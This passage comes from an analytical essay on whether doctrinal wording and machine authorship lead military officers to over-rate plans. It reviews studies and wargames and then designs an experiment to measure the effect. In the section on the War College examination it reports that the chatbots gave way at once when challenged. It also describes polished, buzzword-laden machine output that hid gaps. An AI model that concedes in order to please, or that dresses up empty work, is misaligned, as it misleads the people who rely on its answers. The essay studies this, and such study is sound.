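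That last result counts directly against the third premise, because these readers knew the register well and it lowered their opinion of the author. However, the traditional version was hard to read, largely because definitions interrupted its sentences, so the lawyers may have marked it down for bad sentences rather than for professional vocabulary. Military doctrine, by contrast, asks for short and direct orders.

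Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, a critique by a specialist in contract drafting, raises a more serious problem. It examines one published pair of extracts and finds that the legalese version was far more extreme than real contracts. That version contained the word "scienter", which appeared in only 13 of the contracts filed with the US financial regulator over 60 days, while more than 9,000 used "hereunder". The simplified version, in Adams's view, was still ordinary legalese. If so, the lawyers rejected an exaggerated version of their profession's language in favour of its everyday form, and the study does not show how they would have responded to a contract that did not sound like a lawyer's work.

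Adams also notes that the extracts may have avoided phrases to which many lawyers attach legal consequences, such as "indemnify and hold harmless". Military verbs like "occupy" also have meanings that can be lost in plain words, so an officer could reasonably prefer the doctrinal wording for its content.

Writers seem to believe that the official style has some power. *Even laypeople use legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024) found that ordinary people wrote in a more convoluted way when drafting official laws than when drafting unofficial legal texts of equal complexity, and suggests that convoluted structure signals the authority of law. Together with the work on status, this is fairly good evidence that people use professional language to impress, but the evidence that it impresses fellow professionals is much weaker.

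Outside the armed forces, military words can reduce credibility. Mohapatra, Lydon-Staley and Bassett (2026), in *War in the Abstract*, had 801 American adults read scientific abstracts in neutral language and in language full of war terms. The war terms lowered credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, a small but clear effect, and slightly reduced people's willingness to let the government fund the research. Credibility fell somewhat more among people with a university degree. *From complexity to clarity* cites a related finding that scientists seem more intelligent when their work contains simple words, such as "job" instead of "occupation".

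The participants in the war-language study were laypeople, and the words were mostly metaphors, as when a scientist writes of cells that "patrol" the body, whereas an officer reads about actual patrols. The study therefore doesn't predict that officers will dislike military language, but it counts against the idea that such language makes any text sound more credible. If doctrinal wording helps an author, it probably does so because of what it means to readers who share it.

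### A machine that writes like an officer

A language model can write like an officer, but it has no commission, and nobody can relieve it of its post if an attack fails. Suppose a draft says a bridge will carry 60-ton tanks. An engineer captain who wrote that probably knows some of the tank crews, expects questions from the colonel and would face an inquiry if the bridge collapsed. These reasons to be careful make the captain's sentence more believable than a stranger's. A model can produce the same sentence without having any of them.

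An officer who knows this should stop treating a draft's wording as evidence that its author belongs to the profession, but can still ask who has taken responsibility for it. If the captain signs it, the captain will have to answer for the bridge. That gives the captain a reason to be careful, but the reader can rely on that care only as far as the captain has actually checked the load. A signature is better evidence of checking where signing officers expect questions than where they sign forty pages in ten minutes.

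A model may well know more about bridge loads than a captain does, but an officer should judge that by how often it has got them right, not by its use of a phrase such as "military load classification".

It is less clear whether officers reason this way. Research on chatbots suggests that style still has some social influence when people know they are dealing with a machine. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) compared existing conversations between people and language models with conversations between people, and found that people adapted their style about equally in both. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) cites studies in which users found a chatbot more trustworthy when it matched their style, particularly if they had a considerate and less involved way of talking. It also warns that a constantly changing style can look unstable and damage trust, though this is unlikely to affect a document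 in a fixed format.

Adapting to a machine's style is different from trusting the machine, however. *Mind the Style* (2026) similarly distinguishes a style that changes how people judge a chatbot from one that changes how they write to it. The people in these studies were also holding a conversation, unlike an officer reading a finished order.

Other findings suggest that officers would infer less from doctrinal wording if they knew a machine had written the draft. In the early accommodation research, listeners gave speakers credit for effort, and a model makes no visible effort to sound like an officer. If officers regard the model as a very junior clerk, the Columbia team's finding implies that they may dismiss as jargon the same phrases they would accept from a colonel. Doctrinal wording would then lower their rating of a draft they knew was machine-written, and they might underrate a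 good one.

Some readers have already become more cautious about machine-written text. Employers on the freelance website gave less weight to tailored proposals once a tool could write them, and the section chiefs at Fort Polk refused to treat AI output as validated. Neither case shows which of the two inferences the readers had given up. An officer could stop thinking of the draft as a colleague's work but still assume that its author knows the subject. That officer would ask who is responsible for the plan but might not recalculate the march time.

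## What has been observed when officers judge machine output

In February and March 2026, faculty at the US Army War College, where senior officers study strategy for ten months, gave four chatbots the school's oral examination and graded them as they would grade students. This is the most detailed known record of how military professionals judge machine output. It is relevant to the third premise, that officers rate competence higher when the form is correct, and to the fourth, that they do not lower that rating enough when they know a machine did the work. The other military evidence is a few wargames and planning exercises and some published complaints.

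### Four chatbots before the War College's examiners

Students sit this examination after their core courses. Examiners who have not taught them pick three questions from a list of 12 that the students have already seen. For each question, the student speaks for about five minutes and then spends another ten answering whatever the examiners ask.

Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) describe in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* how three panels, with eight examiners in all, put ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok through the same procedure by voice. The panels gave each system the same instructions and no course readings. They asked two or three of the official questions and followed up as they would with a student. Sessions lasted from 15 minutes to an hour.

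The school's rubric gives equal weight to integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication. The college scores an A+ as 4.333, an A as 4, a B+ as 3.33 and a B, the lowest passing grade, as 3.

| System | Mean grade | Lowest and highest category grade | What examiners remarked on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 3.98 | 3.33 to 4.33 | Long answers that set out a framework first |
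| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | 2.67 to 3.67 | Professional, brief and repetitive answers |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | 3.00 to 3.67 | Strong openings, "flippant and unprofessional" tone |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | 3.00 to 3.67 | A good first answer, then a steep decline |

Boyce and colleagues passed all four systems because the combined grade was always a B or better. However, a student needs at least a B in every category, and ChatGPT's lowest category grade was a B−.

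Claude's lead of 0.6 points appeared in all three panels. The significance test for this lead treats every category grade as a separate observation, although the same examiners gave several grades to the same answers, so the published figure overstates how certain the result is. Only three of the eight examiners are listed with a military rank. The others were mostly civilian academics, who know the military's language but have not all served.

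### Buzzwords that the examiners noticed

One examiner called ChatGPT's answers "buzzwordy", saying they were correct but lacked substance. A panel made the same complaint about Grok. The examiners also caught misused terms. Gemini presented multidomain operations, the Army's concept, as the concept for all the services, and the panel noticed at once. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement process as the current one.

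These listeners knew the vocabulary and still recognized that there was little substance in what was said. This fits the prediction that familiar terms help an expert notice an empty sentence, and is evidence against any version of the third premise in which the right words are enough to impress.

It is harder to tell how much the examiners took off for it. ChatGPT's average corresponds to a B+, which the rubric labels "superior" and describes as above-average thinking with a notable command of concepts. That seems generous for answers without substance, and polish may have raised the grade. But the scale is also narrow, and a B+ is one step above the minimum, so an examiner could give it to a mediocre performance. Boyce and colleagues do not match remarks to grades, so the complaint may also have come from one examiner while the others disagreed.

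Examiners found Grok "arrogant" and "obnoxious" and ChatGPT professional, yet the two had the same average score. This is rough evidence that a professional manner had little effect on the scores, but Grok's answers may have been better in content, which nobody scored separately.

Ten to fifteen minutes into each session, Gemini's voice became deeper and more garbled, and its answers became repetitive. One examiner said the first answer alone would have earned high grades. The repetition probably deserved a lower grade, but an examiner straining to understand the distorted voice may also have lowered the grade more than the content warranted.

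### When communication is part of competence

A third of the grade is for communication, which the rubric defines as presenting complex information clearly, concisely, accurately and in an appropriate tone. This is reasonable to grade because the graduates will brief generals and ministers, and a sound strategy is of little use if nobody can follow it. Orders must also be clear, since subordinates who misread one will carry out the wrong plan. An examiner is therefore right to give a well-spoken answer a high communication grade.

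Examiners would be making a mistake if they let good communication raise the other two grades. Suppose an answer deserves a B for integration, a B for strategic thinking and an A for communication. Its average is 3.33, a fair B+. If the fluent delivery also leads the examiners to raise the first two grades to B+, the average becomes 3.56. Only the additional 0.22 is an error, because the A for communication was deserved.

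The published results are not enough to determine whether this happened. Boyce and colleagues give separate category averages only for Claude, which scored 4.00 for integration, 4.00 for strategic thinking and 3.94 for communication. The averages would be this close if Claude were equally good at all three, but also if the examiners based all three scores on one general impression.

Claude's habit of opening with a framework, in which it named the stakeholders and constraints and stated its approach, is similarly ambiguous. In a good answer the framework is part of the reasoning because the constraints rule out some of the options, but in a poor one it only lists topics. One examiner gave Claude an A+ in every category and praised it as comprehensive and organised, while another preferred speakers who state an opinion and defend it. With one panel, Claude also spoke for nine or ten minutes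 at a time, while the other systems typically stopped within a minute, so the examiners had far more material to reward.

In the discussion afterwards, an examiner said that students "should sound like they've been educated here". For students, using the profession's language well is fairly good evidence that they were educated at the college, but the four systems could largely do the same without any of the readings.

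### What the examiners made of knowing

All eight examiners knew they were listening to machines, so the pilot also bears on the fourth premise. Before the sessions, they predicted grades between B+ and A−, close to what they later gave. They may have judged the technology accurately in advance, or their expectations may have influenced the grades.

Afterwards, six of the eight examiners rated the systems as average or better compared with graduating students. Boyce and colleagues report that frequent users of language models rated the systems below average. At most two examiners can have done so, so the pattern could easily be chance and is weak evidence that experience teaches people to discount machine output.

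One examiner's grades averaged in the A range for all four systems, but in the survey that followed, the examiner predicted below-average to failing grades. The answers may have sounded better than they seemed on reflection, or a question about AI in general may have brought out a scepticism that had not affected the grading. The first explanation would support the fourth premise, because the examiner would have discounted how the answers sounded only after grading them.

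It is unknown whether the examiners over-rated the systems, because no one graded the answers without hearing the delivery. Boyce and colleagues suggest that future examiners read anonymous transcripts. This would show whether knowing that a machine produced the answers changes the grade, but the transcripts would still contain all the professional vocabulary, which could influence the grade too.

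The examiners also had an advantage over an officer reading an order, because they could interrupt. Much of what they learned about the systems' weaknesses came from follow-up questions. When a panel member challenged Claude on a planning error, it replied, "Of course. You're right." The faculty noted that all four systems gave way like this instead of defending a position, as students sometimes do under pressure. An officer who has only a document cannot challenge it this way and has to question its human author instead. Polished wording may therefore make a written plan more convincing than it made these spoken answers.

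### "The machine said it was okay"

The best-known case of a staff relying on a bad machine plan also took place at the War College. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame on 18 July 2025, part of a course for officers who serve on the staffs of theatre armies, the Army's headquarters for whole regions of the world. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI planning tool that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. After earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the start. As soon as they allowed it, the players asked Donovan for a solution.

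Donovan's plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. Wilcox and Metcalf do not specify which limits, but a plan with this fault might send the same transport ships to two islands on the same day. Each line would make sense on its own, and a reader would find the problem only by adding up the ships.

Half an hour into the game, the players realised the plan would not work, but one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to change course and nearly lost.

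At least four things could have caused this. The players may have failed to check the plan because it looked professional. They may have deferred to it because it came from a machine, which psychologists call automation bias. They may have been short of time. They may have anchored on it, staying close to the first proposal they saw, as people also do with proposals from colleagues.

Wilcox and Metcalf do not describe the plan's layout or wording, so its appearance is only a possible explanation for why half an hour passed before anyone found the fault. The same gap in a few plain sentences might have gone unnoticed just as long. The player's remark is better evidence of deference, because the player defended the plan by naming its source after the team had found the fault and the plan no longer looked valid.

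Time pressure could have made the other causes worse, since a team that has worked on one plan for half an hour loses more by starting again. Anchoring can happen without a machine or good form, so a colonel's sketch on a whiteboard could have held the team back in the same way. If anchoring was the cause, the remedy would be to have the players draft their own plan before they look at anyone else's.

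Wilcox and Metcalf accurately describe their evidence as "anecdotal and experiential", since it consists of one team, one plan and one remark. Metcalf was also an examiner in the War College pilot, so the two cases are not fully independent.

The same article reports a different result from a second exercise, held on 1 July 2025, in which Army strategists in their basic course used Donovan to work out a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the tool's first recommendation, so they did not simply adopt its advice on the main point. But neither Donovan nor the students mentioned Taiwan, which the facilitator considered essential. The facilitator had seen other students leave it out since the subject faded from the news, so the tool probably did not cause the omission, but it did not correct it either. Whatever the cause, a document will look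 complete to a reader who overlooks the same thing it omits.

### Officers who left the tool alone

Officers at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College often had no machine output to overrate because they did not ask for any. The college ran five planning exercises in the 2024–2025 academic year and gave a small number of students a language model in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) draws on student surveys and the vendor's record of how often students used the model. One author taught at the college and the other had just graduated from it.

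Students used the model most during mission analysis and less as planning went on. They knew that language models make things up, and they used it mainly outside their own fields. An Army artillery officer was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialties, felt little need to consult it and often found its answers redundant when they did. Students in small groups also tended to settle questions by talking to each other. Some students began enthusiastically but became frustrated when they could not get useful products from the model.

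The students ignored answers from the model, which counts against the idea that officers generally accept whatever a machine writes in the right doctrinal language. Chapa and Cantu think the students under-used the model, and recommend that planning teams compare their work with the model's at fixed points. They may be right, but nobody measured the quality of the ignored answers. Skipping a redundant paragraph does an expert no harm, but the consequences could be serious if the paragraph contains a correct warning.

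The artillery officer consulted the tool on fuel and supply rather than on artillery, where he would probably have noticed a mistake such as a wrong range for a howitzer. He was less able to tell a good answer from a merely fluent one in those areas. His reasoning was sensible, since a model is more likely to be useful for the basics of an unfamiliar field than for adding to an expert's knowledge. But it means that officers may consult these tools most on the subjects where they are least able to spot errors.

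Students who kept using the model late in the process reported better answers. They may have learned to write better prompts, or the students who were easiest to satisfy may have been the ones who continued. The surveys recorded students' opinions of the answers without an independent check, so the reported improvement could reflect better content or growing over-confidence. The exercises did not test whether the form of the answers affected students' judgments, because every student knew the answers came from a model and nobody varied how the answers looked.

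### A revised plan and slightly more trust

A small civilian study gives some idea of how an impression of care might affect trust in a machine's plan. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 people online and showed them short plans in which a robot carries balls between rooms. A conventional planning program wrote some plans, all of them correct, and GPT-4o wrote the others, half of which were wrong. In one version, participants could choose a step from which GPT-4o would rewrite its plan, but the rewritten plans were no more likely to be correct.

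After seeing a rewritten plan, participants rated their trust in the planner at 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 for the model without rewriting. They judged 1.38 out of 2 plans correctly with rewriting and 1.52 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed revision improves a plan, and so checked the rewritten plans less.

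The whole gap in trust could come from a difference in the feedback participants received. With the ordinary model, the researchers told participants whether the plan was right before asking for the second trust rating, and half the time they said it was wrong. With the rewriting version, they showed participants the new plan without saying whether it was right.

The study's result on content was clearer. The researchers translated the conventional program's plans into ordinary language, so they looked much like the model's. Participants still trusted the program far more (5.68 compared with 3.97) when they rated a plan before learning whether it was correct. Some of this difference came from the verdict on an earlier plan, but it suggests that people whose pay depends on accuracy will consider whether a plan works. These plans had only about ten steps, and anyone could follow the balls from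 room to room, so they were much easier to check than a brigade order.

The idea about revision is still worth taking seriously for staffs. When a captain revises an order overnight, the commander can assume that the captain has read it again. If the commander sends back a model's draft with the comment "tighten this up", the model may return a second version within a minute that improves the sentences but leaves a wrong march time unchanged.

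### Complaints about polished and empty work

Some people in and around the armed forces have written that machine text can look better than it is. In Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, points to "workslop", a business term for polished AI products that managers have to correct, and warns that a chatbot gives "a convincing-sounding answer" to a simple request. Burke estimates that ChatGPT can turn nothing into a 70% product within seconds, but that the last few points take real effort and knowledge of the subject. The harm would come if a reader mistook the 70% product for a finished one. The War on the Rocks essay describes a similar danger in plans, where AI hides unresolved priorities behind competent structure.

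Essays that complain about polished but empty drafts are good evidence that such drafts exist in military offices. They are little help in estimating how many readers are fooled, because only readers who notice the emptiness complain about it.

Burke also expects that some subordinates would rather have no feedback than feedback from an AI, even if every word of it were valid. They would be under-rating the feedback because of its source. This may not apply to orders, since people want their own commander's attention in a performance review but mainly want an order to be right.

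Burke worries more about senior leaders, who hear little disagreement and may have great confidence in these tools. His example is Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, who told a convention that "Chat and I are really close lately" and spoke of using the chatbot to help make decisions. If Burke is right, the generals with the most experience of reading plans might be among the least inclined to discount one written by a machine. He offers no data on how they rate machine output.

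Officers had the same complaint about human writing. Burke's first award for a change of station arrived two years late and was plainly another officer's, with the name replaced. Army Times' *Kill the zombies* (2024) reports on an effort by Lythgoe, of the Command and General Staff College, to reform Army prose. On a scale of reading ease from 1 to 100, the thesis of FM 3-0, the Army's manual on operations, scored 9.3, compared with 50.6 for a physicist's article about the Higgs boson. Lythgoe told Army Times that this style "tries to lend itself credibility by being dense" and can hide undeveloped ideas.

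If Lythgoe is right, staffs were producing impressive but empty documents long before language models, and a model trained on the manuals will easily reproduce the habit. But his diagnosis, like the research on status and jargon, concerns writers' motives rather than the effect on readers, and such documents evidently did not convince him.

Many officers judge people by their writing. In *Introducing Professional Writing Skills to Future Naval Officers* (2008), Navy lieutenants Booher and Waisanen argue that officers' correspondence skills "speak volumes about their character and professionalism". They also describe how a junior officer drafts a letter by copying one that the command has already accepted. A senior officer who judges the junior officer's character from that letter may therefore be judging someone else's writing.

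### Experiments on the style of military documents

Researchers have varied the wording and layout of documents for officers, but they did not measure perceived competence. Booher and Waisanen summarise two experiments from before the age of language models. Both compared a "high-impact" style with the bureaucratic style then usual in government. A high-impact document states its main point in the first paragraph and uses headings, lists, short sentences and active verbs. A bureaucratic one buries its purpose and has long paragraphs, abstract nouns and few headings.

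In a 1989 test by James Suchan and Robert Colucci, naval officers read the high-impact version of a text faster, understood it better and needed to reread it less. In 1993, Priscilla Rogers and a colleague named Brown gave Army officers written instructions that included an order to pick up additional materials. More officers complied when the instructions were in the high-impact style.

So form can change what officers do. The likely reason is that they understood the clearer version, which is a benefit of good form and unrelated to over-rating. The results also fit poorly with the third premise, because the less traditional style worked better. An operations order has features of both styles. It has headings and short, direct sentences, but it describes the enemy before the mission and leaves the commander's intent until the third paragraph. It is therefore unclear from the experiments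 whether officers would do better with an order or with the same plan in everyday prose.

A later experiment gives reason to expect that familiar form could make readers more careful. In *The Effect of High-Impact Writing on Decision Making* (Suchan, 1998), employees of a civilian federal agency made decisions from reports in either style. Those who read the high-impact reports did not make significantly better decisions. Their comments suggested that this was because the style was so unlike the agency's usual reports that it struck them as abnormal and distracted them from the content.

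If officers respond in the same way, a plan in everyday words might distract them. An officer who reads "we drive 24 km to the bridge" may wonder why the staff is writing like this and forget to check the arrival time. The familiar standard version would leave more attention for the arithmetic. The claim that standard wording leads officers to over-rate a plan assumes the opposite, but nothing in the military evidence rules this possibility out. Suchan and Dulek (1990), in *A Reassessment of Clarity in Written Managerial Communications*, argued that how effective a document seems depends on the language customs of the organisation that reads it, so a style that works in one headquarters may fail in another.

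A general web search found no study from any country that asked military readers to judge the competence of the same plan with and without doctrinal wording or the standard headings. The search did not cover the research databases arXiv and PubMed or news archives, and armed forces may have run unpublished trials. So far, the only direct support for the third premise among officers is a few remarks and grades that have other explanations. The fourth premise has slightly more support, mainly from the player who trusted Donovan after the plan had failed, but the Marine Corps exercises are evidence against it.

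Suchan and Dulek cite a talk that Suchan and Colucci gave in Atlanta in October 1987 on naval officers' perceptions of high-impact and bureaucratic writing. Its title suggests that the study asked officers what they thought of the two styles, which would be a closer measure of judged competence than reading speed. The search did not find the text of the talk.

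## An experiment that would separate form from content

The missing experiment would measure the form effect, the change in a reader's rating that comes from wording and layout alone. It needs four versions of one plan and, for a first answer, roughly 700 officers. Researchers cannot observe the form effect in a single officer, because anyone who has read one version already knows the plan when reading the next. They can instead assign officers to the versions at random, which makes the groups similar on average in experience and strictness, and then compare the groups' ratings.

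### One plan in four versions

Two of the four versions are orders in doctrinal wording under the five standard headings, and the other two give the same plan in everyday prose. In each pair, one version is sound and the other has planted flaws, such as the 24 km march that the planner timed at 75 minutes. Each officer reads one version and rates the planner's competence from 1 to 7. The table gives a symbol and an invented value for each group's mean rating.

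| | Sound plan | Flawed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrinal wording | $M_{DS}$ = 5.2 | $M_{DF}$ = 4.3 |
| Plain wording | $M_{PS}$ = 5.0 | $M_{PF}$ = 3.6 |

The form effect on flawed plans is $E_F$, and the form effect on sound plans is $E_S$:

$$E_F = M_{DF} - M_{PF} \qquad\qquad E_S = M_{DS} - M_{PS}$$

The difference between them is

$$I = E_F - E_S = (M_{PS} - M_{PF}) - (M_{DS} - M_{DF})$$

The right-hand side is the rating gap between good and bad plans in plain wording, minus the same gap in doctrinal wording. If $I$ is positive, doctrinal wording has narrowed the gap.

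In the invented ratings, doctrinal wording adds 0.7 points to the flawed plan and 0.2 to the sound one, so $I$ is 0.5. The sound plan's lead shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.9. If doctrinal wording had added 0.7 points to both plans, officers would still have over-rated the flawed one, but the sound plan's lead would have stayed at 1.4 points.

The upper limit of the rating scale can also produce a positive $I$. If officers already give the sound plan 6.8 in plain wording, doctrinal wording can add at most 0.2. The sound plan should therefore be decent but not excellent.

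### Approving the plan and searching it for errors

After rating the plan, each officer should also decide whether to approve it, because officers may praise a draft and still reject it. Only then should they search it for errors, since asking people to look for errors changes how they read. Questions about wording should wait until the end, so that they don't draw attention to the jargon. Cruz and Lombrozo dropped a question about how "jargony" the text was from their social media experiment for this reason.

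Researchers would count both the planted flaws each officer finds and the sound passages the officer marks as wrong, because otherwise an officer who underlined every sentence would get a perfect score. If 60% of officers found the march error in plain wording and only 40% found it in doctrinal wording, that would be stronger evidence of harm than any difference in ratings.

### Poorer discrimination or greater readiness to approve

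If officers approve more flawed plans when the plans use doctrinal wording, they may have become worse at telling good plans from bad, or they may be approving more plans of every kind, good and bad. Signal detection theory can distinguish these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it for studying people who have to catch an AI's mistakes, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to people who decide whether to follow an AI's advice.

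Approving a sound plan counts as a hit, and approving a flawed one as a false alarm. With $H$ for the hit rate and $F$ for the false-alarm rate, the two measures are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that $z(50\%)$ is 0 and $z(84\%)$ is about 1. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination. A negative $c$ means that the officer leans towards approving, and a positive $c$ means that the officer leans towards refusing. These approval rates are invented:

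| Wording and outcome | Sound plans approved | Flawed plans approved | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Doctrinal, if officers approve more readily | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 |
| Doctrinal, if officers discriminate less well | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |

A stricter standard would help officers who approve too readily, but those who have trouble telling sound plans from flawed ones need more time or better ways of checking. Jargon helped only weak explanations among Cruz and Lombrozo's lay readers. If officers react the same way, they will approve more flawed plans and about as many sound ones. Both $d'$ and $c$ would then fall.

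The experiment can measure greater readiness to approve drafts as a change in $c$, but whether that readiness does harm depends on how many real drafts are flawed. If nearly all the drafts that reach a commander are sound, most of the plans a strict commander sends back will be good.

Subtracting one approval rate from the other can confuse the two explanations. In the table, when officers approve more readily, the difference between the rates falls from 40 points to 35, although $d'$ hardly changes. Average ratings have the same problem. Players of Bad News, an online game meant to help people recognise misinformation, rated false headlines as less reliable after the game, and researchers took this as a success. A reanalysis in *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found that in all but two cases the players had only become more sceptical of headlines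 in general, including true ones.

One of the two exceptions was a study in India that used different headlines before and after the game without swapping them between participants. Seabrooke and colleagues swapped them, tested 150 people and found no improvement. In the experiment on officers, each scenario and each planted flaw should likewise appear in both wordings, in case some flaws are easier to spot than others.

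The seven-point ratings also allow a signal detection analysis. Seabrooke and colleagues calculated hit and false-alarm rates at every point of their scale, plotted them as a curve and measured the area under it. Here the area would be the chance that a randomly chosen sound plan gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen flawed one, with ties counting as half. It would be 0.5 if readers were guessing and 1 if they rated every sound plan above every flawed one.

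In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. The recommendations made people readier to say yes, lowering $c$ by 0.19 to 0.34, but did not measurably change accuracy or $d'$, so an accuracy score would have missed the effect. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their $c$ was no different. If officers are similar, a colonel may find more flaws than a lieutenant and still approve plans too readily.

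If each officer reads only one plan, researchers can calculate $d'$ only for a whole group. If each reads several, they can calculate it for each officer, but an officer who approves all four sound plans has a hit rate of 100%, for which $z$ is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses the standard remedy, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of sound plans. That officer's hit rate becomes 4.5/5, or 90%.

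### Telling some officers that a machine wrote the draft

To test the fourth premise, that officers do not discount machine drafts enough, the researchers would tell a random half of each group that an AI tool had drafted the plan and tell the other half nothing about the author. At the end, they would ask everyone who or what they thought had written it, because some in the uninformed half will guess.

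Comparing the two halves shows how much officers discount a machine's work, but not whether they discount it enough. Judging that requires a benchmark rating. Experienced planners could provide one by checking the plan against a full list of its flaws, without a time limit, and rating it on the same scale. Suppose they rate the plan 3.0, while uninformed officers rate the doctrinal version 4.3 and informed officers rate it 3.9. The informed officers' rating is 0.4 points lower than the uninformed officers' rating, but still 0.9 points above the benchmark.

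Some of that 0.9 may not come from form, because officers can miss a march error in any wording. If informed officers give the plain version 3.4, 0.4 points come from missed flaws and 0.5 from the doctrinal wording. The researchers should make the same comparison for the sound plan, because a discount large enough for the flawed plan could lead officers to under-rate the sound one.

Results from military samples differ on how much such a label matters. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), 236 West Point cadets identified aircraft and then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. They changed their answers 6.5% of the time with the AI and 6.1% with the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was said to have "undergone extensive testing" and 4.6% when testing was said to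 be still under way. The experiment on officers should therefore use one fixed description of the AI tool, because a phrase about testing could matter more than whether the adviser is a machine.

*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. If officers treat drafts the same way, informed officers may rate even the doctrinal version lower than it deserves, which would make the fourth premise false. However, both studies were about targets, and a staff document has much more wording for a reader to react to.

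### How many officers the experiment needs

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, while accepting a 5% chance of a false positive. For an effect of $\delta$ points and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of officers in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{k\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. $k$ is the number of group means in the comparison, and each mean adds its own random error.

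Suppose the effect is half a point and the standard deviation is 1.2. Comparing two groups, for example to measure $E_F$, takes 2 × 7.84 × 1.44 / 0.25, or about 91 officers in each group. Measuring a half-point $I$ involves four means, so it takes about 181 officers in each of four groups, or 724 in all. With groups of that size, the experiment would also have about an 80% chance of detecting the fall in $d'$ from 1.05 to 0.51 in the table.

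A standard deviation of 1.2 may be too low. The variances that Cruz and Lombrozo report imply about 1.8 for their lay readers. If officers vary as much, each of the four groups would need about 407 people, or 1,628 in total. If every officer instead read four different plans, one of each type, the study would need only about 300 officers, because each would serve as their own comparison. But an officer who sees both wordings may guess what the study is about.

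Smaller experiments can easily miss this kind of effect. Cruz and Lombrozo calculated that 1,000 people would give them 98.5% power to detect the difference between form effects that their earlier data suggested, but only 48.5% if the true difference was half as large. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), which crossed errors in student advising with AI involvement, needed only 158 people because it was designed to detect a larger effect. In the four-group design here, an effect that large would be a difference of 1.2 points instead of half a point.

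Telling half the officers that a machine drafted the plan means the experiment needs even more officers. To detect a half-point change in $E_F$ from telling them, researchers need 181 officers in each of the four groups that read a flawed plan. To detect a half-point change in $I$, they need about 362 in each of eight groups, or 2,896 officers, which is more than took part in the Israeli study.

A sample of 724 seems possible. Kahn and colleagues invited 529 West Point cadets to take a survey, and 45% completed it, for bonus points equal to 0.1% of the course. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a randomised survey experiment with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, so senior officers will take part in such research too. But the cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and reading a plan and searching it for errors would take much longer.

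### What else changes in a plain version

Doctrinal terms can carry content that a plain version loses. If "occupies OBJ FALCON" becomes "goes to the bridge", the battalion can no longer learn from the order that it should expect no resistance, and officers would be right to rate the order lower. As a safeguard, separate planners could each take one version and mark its units, routes, times and tasks on a map. Any difference between the maps would mean that the versions differ in content.

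Restoring the lost precision makes the plain version longer. "Moves to the bridge and takes control of it, expecting no enemy resistance" uses 13 words where the order uses three. Readers may take length as a sign of effort, and a longer plan may also have more content. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found a rank correlation between length and score of 0.70 without a length limit and 0.26 with a 3,000-word limit. Cutting other parts of the plain version would equalise the lengths but remove content. It is safer to choose passages with few technical verbs, or to add a doctrinal version that spells out its terms and is as long as the plain one.

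Officers may also read an unfamiliar layout more slowly and rate it lower because it tired them, much as Suchan's civilian employees were distracted by reports in an unusual style. A practice plan in plain prose would make the layout more familiar. The researchers should record reading times, but adjusting the ratings for them would not solve the problem, because officers may read the standard format faster precisely because they trust it. Ease of reading could also favour the plain version and make the form effect negative. *From complexity to clarity* describes a general preference for simple over complex wording.

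Even a clear result would not show whether the vocabulary or the headings had caused it. Two more versions, one with plain words under the five headings and one with doctrinal words and no headings, would separate the two effects.

### Materials that researchers could reuse

Using the released MA-Bench packets and requirements would save months of work. The requirements include named mistakes that could serve as planted flaws, such as presenting an attribution made with moderate confidence as a confirmed fact. Another flaw could be an omission, such as replacing the names of seven partner governments with "willing regional partners." The flaws need testing with experts first, because the four planners split evenly on 26 of the 190 items they graded, and an officer who misses a disputed flaw hasn't clearly made a mistake.

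MA-Bench does not supply a sound plan, so planners would have to correct one of its briefs until it met at least the critical requirements. The corrected brief would still be a mission analysis, so they would have to turn it into an order to test the five-paragraph format.

Cruz and Lombrozo have published their explanations and the wording of their questions, including one about gaps in an explanation and one about the expertise of its source. The War College's rubric has a separate grade for communication, so officers could praise a plan's presentation without also raising their grade for its thinking.

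### Results that would count against the argument

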